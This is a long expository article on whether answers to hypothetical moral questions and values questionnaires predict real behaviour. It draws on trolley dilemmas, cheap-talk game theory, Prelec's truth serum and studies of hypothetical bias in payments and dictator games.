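# Whether answers to hypothetical moral questions predict behaviour, and what follows for measuring values by questionnaire

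## Moral vignettes, values questionnaires and three ways an answer can match behaviour

A moral vignette is a short description of an imagined situation, followed by a question about what is right or what the respondent would do. In a values questionnaire, respondents instead rate general statements about right and wrong, or about what matters to them, and researchers turn the ratings into scores. Psychologists and survey researchers have relied on both for decades, partly because they are cheap and partly because researchers are not allowed to stage many of the situations they want to study, such as letting one person die to save others. Researchers now also give the same vignettes and questionnaires to AI systems.

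Answering a moral vignette or values questionnaire has no real consequences, but people who use the answers to measure values usually expect them to predict behaviour. Someone who scores high on caring for strangers, for example, should be more likely to help one. Researchers can test this by comparing hypothetical choices with real ones. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) did so in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* by putting students in front of two cages of live mice and a button that supposedly redirected an electric shock. Such comparisons are easy to misread because the questions differ more than their wording suggests, and because answers can match behaviour in three ways that don't always occur together.

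### The trolley problem

The best-known vignette has two main versions. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) gives a typical modern wording of both. In the switch version, a runaway train is heading for five people on the main track, and one person stands on a side track. If you do nothing, the train kills the five. If you flip a switch, the train takes the side track and kills the one. In the footbridge version, you stand on a bridge over the track next to a large person, whose body would slow the train. Pushing this person off the bridge saves the five, but you weigh too little to save them by jumping yourself. In both versions, acting kills one person and saves five, but people are less willing to push than to flip the switch.

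Both are *sacrificial dilemmas*, choices between letting several be harmed and actively harming fewer. Psychologists call the option with the least total harm *utilitarian* and the option of not actively harming anyone *deontological*, after the families of ethical theory they associate with each.

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley dilemma in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge version. The philosopher Guy Kahane, commenting on an essay by the psychologist Paul Conway in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, points out that Foot found it obvious that one should divert the train, and Thomson found it clear that one should not push someone off the footbridge. The philosophical problem was to find a principle that explains both verdicts, which Foot wanted for the debate on abortion. Psychologists later used such dilemmas to measure people, which neither philosopher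 was trying to do. They give each respondent ten or fifteen dilemmas and treat the overall tendency to favour the utilitarian option as a score.

### Three questionnaires

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) has two halves. In the first, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second, they agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". The questionnaire sums six answers to give a score from 0 to 30 on each of five "foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, purity). Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. Two further items are unscored and check for attention, since a respondent who rates being good at maths as highly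 relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) presents a revised version with 36 items, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality and averages the answers instead of summing them.

Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire asks respondents to read lines about different people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and say how much like them each person is. Researchers infer respondents' values from the portraits they say they resemble. This example represents conformity. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) reasons that people may recognise their values in a comparison even if they have never put them into abstract words.

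Each value's score is the average of a few items. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers often subtract each person's mean rating from all their ratings, a step that Borg and Bardi discuss in *Centering Ratings on Values*. If two people both give benevolence a 5, but one averages 5 over the whole questionnaire and the other 3.5, their centred scores for benevolence are 0 and 1.5. Schwartz argues for using relative priorities on the grounds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so how highly someone rates benevolence matters less than whether they rate it above power or achievement.

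The *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* of Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) has nine statements, each rated for agreement on a seven-point scale. Four concern *instrumental harm*, for example whether you may torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern *impartial beneficence*, for example whether morality requires you to give up your own leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life. Researchers average the two groups separately, a deliberate departure from the trolley tradition, because willingness to push someone else off a bridge is weak evidence of willingness to give up anything oneself.

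Researchers use these scores to compare groups, such as liberals and conservatives or people in different countries, and to explain or predict behaviour. Atari and colleagues list studies that relate moral foundations scores to voting, charitable giving and reluctance to vaccinate.

### Judgement, intention and act

A *judgement* is a statement of what is right, an *intention* is a statement of what one would do, and an *act* is what one does. The questionnaires mostly collect judgements, but in one item of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, respondents say whether, as soldiers, they would obey an order they disagreed with. Their answer is an intention, yet it counts towards the same authority total as judgements about respect and tradition. A Schwartz portrait yields a self-description, which is neither a judgement nor an intention.

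Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) demonstrated the difference in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*. They gave 240 students fifteen moral dilemmas and nine non-moral ones, and after each asked "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?". On the non-moral dilemmas, 89% of the answers to each question were sensible. On the moral ones, 43% of the answers about acceptability were utilitarian, compared with 51% of the answers about what the student would do, so some students said they would do something they had just called unacceptable.

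One might hope to correct for this by adding eight points to every judgement. That fails, because the gap changes sign. Half the groups read versions in which the researchers varied who the victim was. With a stranger as victim, 50% called the sacrifice acceptable and 58% said they would carry it out. With a parent, child or sibling, 38% called it acceptable and only 30% said they would. (The captions of the paper's two tables of results seem to have changed places; the description of the method makes clear which figures belong to which versions.)

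Earlier studies that Jiang and Harvey review found wider gaps in the same direction as the overall one. In one, 85% said they would act and 65.1% thought it permissible; in another, 52.5% said they would act although 65.7% thought it wrong. Jiang and Harvey got the opposite result, first with English participants and then with Chinese ones. However, they had asked how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable, not whether the participant did, and participants put that number higher than their own likelihood of acting. This small change in the question was apparently enough to reverse the result.

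Judgements and intentions also respond to different things. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that participants were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone when a bare dilemma was given a scenario that made the sacrifice look like the only remedy and an effective one. The added scenario did not make them more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. The review in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes a study in which people with more psychopathic traits said more often that they would sacrifice someone, but their judgements of acceptability were unrelated to those traits. So asking people what they would do is more informative about who is dangerous than asking what is acceptable.

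These students only said what they would do, but the terms used in the literature obscure this. Tassy and colleagues call the answer to "Would you…?" a "choice of action", and Jiang and Harvey label theirs "behavior". In both papers the answer is an intention, which respondents can state without facing the consequences of acting on it.

### Three kinds of validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. The usual evidence is a pattern of correlations with related measures. Atari and colleagues report, for instance, that care scores correlate with empathy, and authority scores with respect for tradition. Sacrificial dilemmas have a well-known validity problem, because a "yes" to pushing one person off a footbridge to save five can come from concern for the five or from indifference to harming the one. People with antisocial traits accept more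 sacrificial harm, so a "yes" can't be read simply as utilitarian conviction. Conway describes how researchers added dilemmas in which the harm does not bring about the better outcome, which let them estimate aversion to harming and concern for outcomes separately. Antisocial respondents were low on both.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the later outcome it is supposed to predict. Good construct validity does not guarantee it. A person's scores on two questionnaires may match closely because they filled in both with the same self-image in mind, even if neither score predicts well how they act in difficult circumstances.

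*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the setting in which it was found. The Schwartz items deliberately name no context because, in Schwartz's theory, values hold across situations. Anyone who applies the scores to conduct at work or in an emergency relies on that assumption. Moving between populations raises a further problem. Atari and colleagues note that Iranians and Americans use the original moral foundations items so differently that researchers cannot compare their raw scores directly.

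### Level, rank and effect agreement

Suppose a study records whether each of 100 people says they would help and whether they actually help. In this invented example, sixty say they would help, and sixty help.

| | Helps | Does not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Says no | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This is perfect *level agreement*, meaning that the same share of people choose the option in the hypothetical and the real version. The answers predict the total exactly but are no help in predicting what any individual will do, since 36 of the 60 people who said yes helped and 24 of the 40 who said no helped, which is 60% of each group.

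*Rank agreement* means that the people who lean more towards an option in their answers are also likelier to take it in fact. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect one). For a table with two rows and two columns, write *a* and *b* for the top row and *c* and *d* for the bottom row. Then

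r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

In the table above, *ad* is 36 × 16 = 576 and *bc* is 24 × 24 = 576, so the correlation is zero.

Now let eighty say yes and forty help, all of them from among the eighty.

| | Helps | Does not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Says no | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Eighty people said yes and 40 helped, a gap of 40 percentage points, so one could fairly report that people overstate their kindness by a factor of two. The answers still help predict who will act. Nobody who said no helped, and half of those who said yes did. The correlation is 800 / √3,840,000, or about 0.41, which is the highest value possible with these totals because all the helpers had said yes. A gap in levels therefore limits this correlation, and 0.41 may mean that the answers separate helpers from non-helpers as well as the totals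 allow.

*Effect agreement* holds if a change in the situation moves stated answers and real choices in the same direction and by a similar amount. Suppose that increasing the number of people in need from five to fifty raises the share who say they would help from 60% to 75%, and the share who do help from 40% to 55%. The stated and actual shares differ by 20 points in both situations, but each rises by 15 points. Researchers can test for effect agreement and level agreement by giving the hypothetical and real versions to separate groups, but to test for rank agreement they need both responses from each person.

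The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the answers will be used. A charity that budgets from pledges needs level agreement, an employer who screens applicants with an integrity test needs rank agreement, and a psychologist who wants to know whether physical contact makes people reluctant to harm others needs only effect agreement. A study that refutes one kind of agreement does not rule out the other two.

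### Reading an odds ratio

Many papers report an odds ratio in place of a correlation. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. A third invented table:

| | Helps | Does not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Says no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Among those who say yes, the odds of helping are 30/20, or 1.5. Among those who say no, they are 20/30, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups are equally likely to help, and a ratio below 1 would mean that people who say yes are less likely to help.

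The yes group is one and a half times as likely to help as the no group (60% against 40%), though the odds ratio of 2.25 is often misread as "more than twice as likely". The correlation is a modest 0.2. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare. If 2% of the no group helped, for example, an odds ratio of 2.25 would put the yes group at about 4.4%.

When a predictor has several levels, the odds ratio usually applies to each step between them. Tassy and colleagues varied the victim's closeness across four levels, from immediate family to stranger, and found an odds ratio of 1.17 for "is it acceptable?" and 1.49 for "would you?". These ratios compound over the three steps. At 1.49 per step, the odds multiply by about 3.3, which fits the rise from 30% to 58% in the share of students who said they would sacrifice the victim. At 1.17 per step, they multiply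 by about 1.6, which fits the rise from 38% to 50% in the share who found it acceptable. The number of lives saved had an odds ratio of 1.19 for both questions, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that numbers made no difference. Answers to the two hypothetical questions therefore differed in how strongly they depended on kinship, but not in how strongly they depended on the number of lives saved.

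## When an answer that costs nothing carries information

An answer can carry information even when lying has no direct penalty, because a speaker with nothing to gain from misleading the listener has no reason to lie. Game theorists call such answers *cheap talk*, meaning messages that have no direct consequences for the sender, bind nobody and cannot be checked. A common objection to values questionnaires is that such answers are worthless, but Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think the objection rests on a confusion. Listeners act on what they are told, and speakers usually care what listeners do.

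In their example, a firm called Rayco has two jobs and wants to hire Sally for one of them. The first job needs high ability, and an able person would do the second one badly out of boredom. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the first job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she wants that job whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability even if hers were low, so Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

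People who answer questions about morality probably fall between these two cases. They may want to look a little stricter than they are, but not fanatical. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens in between.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

A *sender* knows a number θ between 0 and 1, called the state. The sender sends a message to a *receiver*, who doesn't know θ and chooses an action *a* after reading the message. In the simplest version, every value of θ is equally likely and the payoffs are quadratic:

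receiver's payoff = −(a − θ)²

sender's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants the action *a* to equal the state θ, while the sender wants it to be higher than θ by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Both know *b*. In a questionnaire, θ is the respondent's real strictness, *a* is the researcher's estimate of it, and *b* is how much stricter the respondent wants to look.

Suppose respondents reported their strictness as an exact number and the researcher believed them. Everyone would then add *b*. If the researcher subtracted *b*, everyone would add 2*b*, and so on without end. Exact reports therefore can't be an *equilibrium*, in which neither side gains by changing what it does.

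Sobel and Crawford showed that vague reports can be. In every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. Exaggerating then means claiming to belong to the next interval up, and for most senders that overshoots. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, which they repaired in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem itself is correct.)

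The lengths of the intervals are determined by the people at the boundaries. Someone on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise people just beside the boundary would switch. The researcher responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *U*, the midpoints lie *L*/2 below the boundary and *U*/2 above it, so the point halfway between them is (*U* − *L*)/4 above the boundary. The person on the boundary is indifferent only if this point is their favourite estimate, which is *b* above the boundary. Therefore *U* = *L* + 4*b*, meaning that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

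With N intervals, the first of length *x*, the lengths must add up to 1:

Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval has positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, and the largest whole number N that satisfies this is the largest number of distinguishable messages. Dean (2017) derives the same limit in lecture notes titled *Cheap Talk*.

Take b = 1/20, so respondents want to look stricter than they are by a twentieth of the scale. Three messages are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is less than 1. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each of the next two is 0.2 longer than the one before. The cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the researcher's three estimates are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Even if a questionnaire offered seven boxes, these respondents could convey only three different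 messages.

With b = 1/4, even two messages are too many, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 is exactly 1. The answers carry no information, so the researcher's best estimate is 0.5 for everyone.

The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several values of *b*. The squared correlation is 1 minus the sum of the cubed interval lengths.

| Wish to look stricter (b) | Distinguishable messages | Range covered by the strictest message | Correlation of estimate with real strictness |
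|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | none |

So a moderate wish to look good reduces rank agreement much less than one might expect. It doesn't bias the average estimate if the researcher interprets the answers as the model assumes. With b = 1/20, the estimates average 0.5, the true average. Level errors appear when a researcher takes exaggerated answers at face value or doesn't know how much respondents exaggerate, which is common in practice.

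Unflattering answers are also more precise than flattering ones. With b = 1/20, the most lenient answer narrows a person's position to 13% of the scale, while the strictest covers more than half of it. People who admit to being lenient are easy to believe because nobody stricter wants to pass for them. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a variant of the model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's bias. In that variant, unbiased senders can reveal low states exactly, but not high ones.

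The result depends on strictness varying continuously, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. If people came in only four types, at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the smallest possible exaggeration would be 1/4, so anyone who wanted to look stricter by less than 1/8 would rather tell the truth. In Wolitzky's example, people want to look stricter by 3/16. The most lenient type then gains by claiming to be the next type up, because the resulting estimate is 1/16 away from the one this person would like best, instead of the 3/16 that telling the truth would give.

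Comparisons can be credible even when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is. The buyer learns nothing from "This one is excellent", since the seller would say it anyway. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The same reasoning supports Schwartz's centred scores, though his own argument did not need it. Respondents who want to look good on every value may still be honest about which value comes first. This reasoning fails if they think benevolence looks better than power, as many people surely do.

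### Being believed

Every cheap-talk game also has a *babbling equilibrium*, which the table leaves out. If the researcher ignores all answers, respondents may as well tick boxes at random, and if they do, the researcher is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd in cases like Sally's first one, where speaker and listener share a language and neither gains from a misunderstanding. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

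They call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. They add a second test for messages about the speaker's own plans. Such a message is *self-committing* if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry out the plan. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2". She wants Roberto to believe it only if she is going there, and once he believes it she has a reason to go. The message passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it.

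A promise to work hard on a joint project can fail both. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each partner earns more by slacking, whatever the other does. So Susan wants Roberto to work hard whether or not she will, and his believing her promise gives her no reason to keep it.

Robert Aumann described an intermediate case in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by hunting stag too. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag, getting 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that the message is not credible. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but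 suspect that talking would help anyway.

The question "Would you push the man off the footbridge?" is also about a plan, but nobody plans around the answer. Saying "yes" therefore gives the respondent no new reason to push, unlike Susan's announcement, which gave her a reason to go to Eatery 2. For the same reason, the respondent can't exploit anyone by answering falsely, as a slacking partner could.

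### What cheap talk is not

An honest answer can be cheap talk, because talk is cheap when it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, whether or not the speaker believes what they say. Lying is even hard to define in the Crawford–Sobel model, where messages get their meaning only from how senders use them. Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work equally well as messages. Survey researchers also use "cheap-talk scripts", which warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but these have little to do with the game-theoretic idea.

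A *costly signal* works because sending it is harder or less attractive for people who lack the quality it signals. In Michael Spence's theory, which Farrell and Rabin use for contrast, an able Sally might get more education than a less able one would think worthwhile. An employer can then infer something about her ability from her degree, even if she would say anything to get the job. A moral equivalent would be giving up every other Saturday to work in a homeless shelter. Someone indifferent to homeless people could do it too, but would find it a lot to give up just to look kind.

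In *Towards a General Theory of Survey Response*, Cavaille, Chen and Van der Straeten try to make respondents give something up when they answer strongly. Respondents get a budget of points to spread over the questions, and the votes they cast on a question use up points equal to the square of their number. With 100 points, a respondent could cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four. Respondents don't have enough points to answer every question strongly, so their votes should show what they care about most. But the points have no use outside the survey, so a respondent who wants to look strict can still put them all into strict answers.

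A *binding commitment* changes what the speaker can do later or the consequences of doing it. A standing order to a charity is a binding commitment if there is a penalty for cancelling it. Saying that one intends to give is cheap talk, as is a company's published pledge if breaking it has no consequences. Verifiable evidence differs from cheap talk because only some people can produce it. For example, only donors have a record of giving blood last month, though anyone can claim to have done so.

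None of these distinctions covers sincere mistakes, because in the Crawford–Sobel model the sender knows the state, whereas a respondent may not. Suppose a woman believes she would report a colleague's fraud and says so, but would in fact keep quiet. She doesn't want to mislead anyone, so her *b* is zero, and her answer reveals her belief perfectly. Making people more honest can at most bring their answers closer to what they believe about themselves.

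### Questions that may affect a decision

Economists who estimate the value of public goods such as clean rivers depend on surveys because these goods aren't sold in markets. In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, Carson and Groves (2010) explain and extend a theory they published in 2007. They call a question *consequential* if respondents think their answers may influence a decision they care about. Respondents then have a reason to use their answers to get what they want, as voters do. If an answer can't influence anything, or the respondent doesn't care about the outcome, the question is *inconsequential*. Every answer then serves the respondent equally well, so standard economic theory doesn't predict how people will respond.

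A consequential question can give people reason to answer honestly or strategically, depending on its form. Suppose a town asks residents whether it should improve the water supply at a compulsory cost of $250 each, and more "yes" answers make the improvement more likely. Residents can then only lose by misstating whether they want the improvement at that price, however their neighbours answer. Carson and Groves cite a case in Rhode Island in which a survey of this kind preceded a binding vote. At $250, 48% were in favour in the survey and 46% in the vote, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

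Adding a third option can give respondents a reason to choose something other than their favourite. Suppose a respondent likes plan C best, then the status quo, then plan B. If C looks hopeless and B might win, the respondent's best answer is the status quo.

Voluntary payment creates a different incentive. If a charity asks whether you would give to a new nature reserve, a "yes" makes the charity more likely to start the project, and you can decide later whether to pay. So people who want the reserve have a reason to say yes even if they plan to let others pay for it. Carson and Groves report that surveys substantially overstate voluntary donations and tend to overstate purchases of new products, for which the incentive is similar. They object to blaming the whole gap on survey bias, because actual donations understate what the reserve is worth to people who let others pay.

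Carson and Groves also dismiss many experiments on hypothetical choices because these compare real decisions with inconsequential questions, and no government agency would pay for a survey that it meant to ignore. This argument may hold for environmental policy, but most moral vignettes used to measure values, such as trolley problems, are inconsequential questions. The experiments they set aside are therefore the relevant ones here.

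When the answer to a moral question does have consequences, though, it may or may not be informative. A government that polls citizens on whether to legalise assisted dying gives those who care about the issue a reason to answer honestly. An employer who uses a values questionnaire to choose between applicants puts the applicants in Sally's position when she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, because the dishonest ones want to look honest as much as the others do.

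### The anonymous respondent

Suppose someone fills in a moral questionnaire online, anonymously and for a fixed fee. They will never meet the researcher and won't earn more by misreporting. These conditions don't by themselves establish that *b* is zero or that the answers will be honest.

But that conclusion requires the respondent to have a reason to tell the truth, as well as no reason to lie. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a sender with no bias still wants the receiver to get the state right, but our respondent may not care. If all answers are equally good for the respondent, then telling the truth is a best response, and so is ticking the middle box on every question. Wolitzky raises a related worry that when a model's sender is indifferent between all messages, the message could depend on small independent preferences that the model leaves out, rather than on the state.

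How much questionnaire answers reveal therefore depends heavily on people's small preferences, such as a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites experiments suggesting that people dislike lying in itself. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and point to bargaining experiments in which participants who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers. Even a mild preference for honesty is enough to produce truthful answers when people have no reason to lie.

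Other small preferences work against accurate answers. Respondents may want to finish quickly, or to think well of themselves, which anonymity doesn't prevent. They may also doubt that the survey is anonymous. Or they may look for a hidden purpose, which Carson and Groves consider a particular danger of inconsequential questions. For example, participants in an experiment might suspect that generous-sounding answers will get them into a later round with real money.

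The objection that answers are worthless when nothing is at stake for the respondent is weakest for anonymous questionnaires, because respondents have little motive to deceive. But anonymity doesn't give them a reason to think hard about the question or help them know how they would behave.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

One reply is to pay people for honest answers. This seems impossible when nobody can check the answers, but Dražen Prelec found a way in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

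ln (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is the geometric mean. (The geometric mean of 10% and 40% is √(0.1 × 0.4), or 20%.) A second score rewards accurate predictions, so respondents have a reason to take those seriously too.

Suppose 30% of respondents say that pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable, and the average prediction was 20%. Everyone who said "acceptable" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the predictions for "not acceptable" averaged 80%, that answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The rarer answer scores higher because it was more common than people had expected, so a respondent who simply guessed the majority view would have got the lower score.

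People can expect a higher score for answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of people find the push acceptable. A person who finds it acceptable will then give the higher figure a probability of 3/4 and expect 50% of people to find it acceptable. A person who does not will give the higher figure a probability of 1/3 and expect about 33%. People therefore expect their own opinion to be more common than the average prediction for it, so they expect their true answer to score well. If everyone else answers honestly, a person who finds the push acceptable expects to score about 0.11 by saying so and −0.19 by denying it. A person who finds it unacceptable expects to score about 0.05 by telling the truth and −0.28 by lying.

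The argument assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. Those who share an opinion must draw the same conclusion from it about what others think, and those with different opinions must draw different conclusions. Respondents must also care more about the score than about looking good, and expect others to be honest. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium. If everyone swapped "acceptable" and "unacceptable" in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would be the same.

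The assumption of shared beliefs is doubtful for moral questions. A member of a strict religious community and a student at a secular university may have quite different ideas about what most people think, and a score based on comparing predictions could then reward the wrong answer. But the scheme does show that it is possible to reward honesty without a way to check it.

The truth serum can't correct people's sincere mistakes about what they would do, because its calculation doesn't use their actual behaviour. Suppose 80% of people honestly believe that they would help a stranger in danger, but only 40% would. The truth serum compares the 80% with what people predicted about each other's answers, so those who are wrong about themselves earn as much as those who are right.

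## How choices change when they have real costs

Researchers have to offer the same choice with and without real consequences to find out whether people correctly predict what they would do. Economists have done this most often, because they rely on surveys to value public goods and need to know how far off the answers are. Most of their comparisons involve payments, and some involve sharing money with a stranger. Psychologists have added choices in which sparing someone pain costs money.

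### Measuring the gap

*Hypothetical bias* is a systematic difference in level between stated answers and *incentivised choices*, which are choices whose consequences someone carries out. Economists usually express it as a ratio:

mean stated amount ÷ mean actual amount

Suppose a charity asks five people how much of £10 they would donate, and they say £10, £8, £5, £5 and £2, a mean of £6. It then gives five similar people £10 each, and they donate £8, £5, £5, £2 and nothing, a mean of £4. The ratio of the hypothetical mean to the real one is 6/4, or 1.5, so the hypothetical donations were 50% higher on average. A ratio of 1 would mean the two means match, and a ratio below 1 would mean the real one was higher.

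The ratio depends on what one counts. The people in this example said they would keep £4 on average but actually kept £6, so the ratio for money kept is 0.67. When the sums are more uneven, the two ratios can make the same gap look very different.

### What people say they would pay

Economists usually check statements of *willingness to pay*, the most someone would pay for something. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about three.

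Four years later, Murphy, Allen and colleagues argued in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* that people overstate values less than was usually thought. Of 59 studies that reported both stated and actual values, they kept the 28 that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for both. These studies gave 83 ratios of stated to actual value, with a mean of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35.

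The mean and median differ because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If five studies find ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 8.0, the median is 1.3 and the mean is 2.6, which is far from all five. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08. Leaving out the largest would lower the mean from 2.60 to about 2.33 and barely change the median. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical study, though the high ratios that raise the mean show that a survey can occasionally be badly wrong.

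Extreme results can also distort conclusions about what causes the bias. List and Gallet concluded that people misstate the payment they would accept for giving something up more than the price they would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues point out that only eight observations concerned accepting payment, and that two of these came from a single study with ratios at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study also used different methods for the stated and actual values. List and Gallet's conclusion depended on those two observations. Their finding that the bias is smaller for private goods than for public ones still held after the same checks, though Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence for it in their own data.

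Later reviews use more data, but there is still no agreed number. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, covered 131 studies, mainly to find out which survey methods reduce the gap. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated the overstatement at a factor of two. It also criticises the practice of arbitrarily dropping extreme results.

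The gap between stated and real payments seems to grow with the stated amount. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, real payments are about equal to the stated amount when it is $10, about two thirds of it when it is $21.50, and about half of it when it is $32.50. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the stated amount is also the numerator of the ratio of stated to real payments. If a survey's stated amount is too high by chance, its ratio will be too high as well.

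The same model explains 83% of the variation in actual values (on a logarithmic scale) from stated values alone. So surveys are quite good for separating expensive goods from cheap ones, even when the stated amounts are wrong. But this shows only that the goods rank in a similar order, which is easy to achieve when actual values range from 7 cents to $95.50. It doesn't establish that the people who state higher amounts pay more.

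### Dividing money with a stranger

Buying things is a poor stand-in for moral conduct. Economists have a better one in the *dictator game*, in which one person receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to someone else, who has no say. Giving costs the first person money, the recipient cannot retaliate, and most people think sharing is kind.

In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people in Britain, recruited through an online platform, to divide £1 with an anonymous participant. They paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another, and nobody in a third, and told participants which arrangement applied. All three groups gave about 42% on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants, the unpaid group gave 41.1%, the group with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave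 42.4%, and the group in which everyone was paid gave 31.4%.

*Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!* (Mitani and Hanaki, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1,341 Japanese adults who could donate to UNICEF. For scale, 1,000 yen buys about as much in Japan as $10 does in the United States.

| Sum to divide | Given, hypothetical | Given, everyone paid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | about 42% | about 42% | about 1.0 |
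| £5 (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | 41.1% | 31.4% | 1.31 |
| 100 yen (Mitani and Hanaki) | 37% | 34% | 1.09 |
| 1,000 yen (Mitani and Hanaki) | 30% | 18% | 1.67 |

The gap between how generous people say they would be and how generous they actually are is small when the sum is small. The obvious explanation is that a pound is too little to tempt people to keep it. Even the larger gaps are modest compared with those that critics of hypothetical questions warn about.

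However, averages can match even when the choices behind them differ. With £1 at stake, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that hypothetical answers were less scattered than paid ones, although economists usually expect unpaid answers to be careless and therefore more scattered. The hypothetical group had 6 to 10 percentage points more people at or near an equal split by most of their measures, and 2 to 3 points fewer who gave away all or nearly all of the money. *Imagine being a nice guy*, by Bühren and Kundt, had earlier reported a similar result: small real payments made equal splits less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common. An equal split is probably the first answer that comes to mind when no money is at stake.

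The hypothetical groups may not have believed that their choices were hypothetical, either. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave another 299 people one of three versions of the instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Among those who read that the payments were "hypothetical", fewer than 30% ruled out real payment, and the average estimate of its likelihood was 30%. Among those told to imagine the situation, only 10% ruled it out. Among those who read that "unfortunately" the money was not real, 70% did. Nearly everyone passed an attention check, so carelessness probably doesn't explain these answers.

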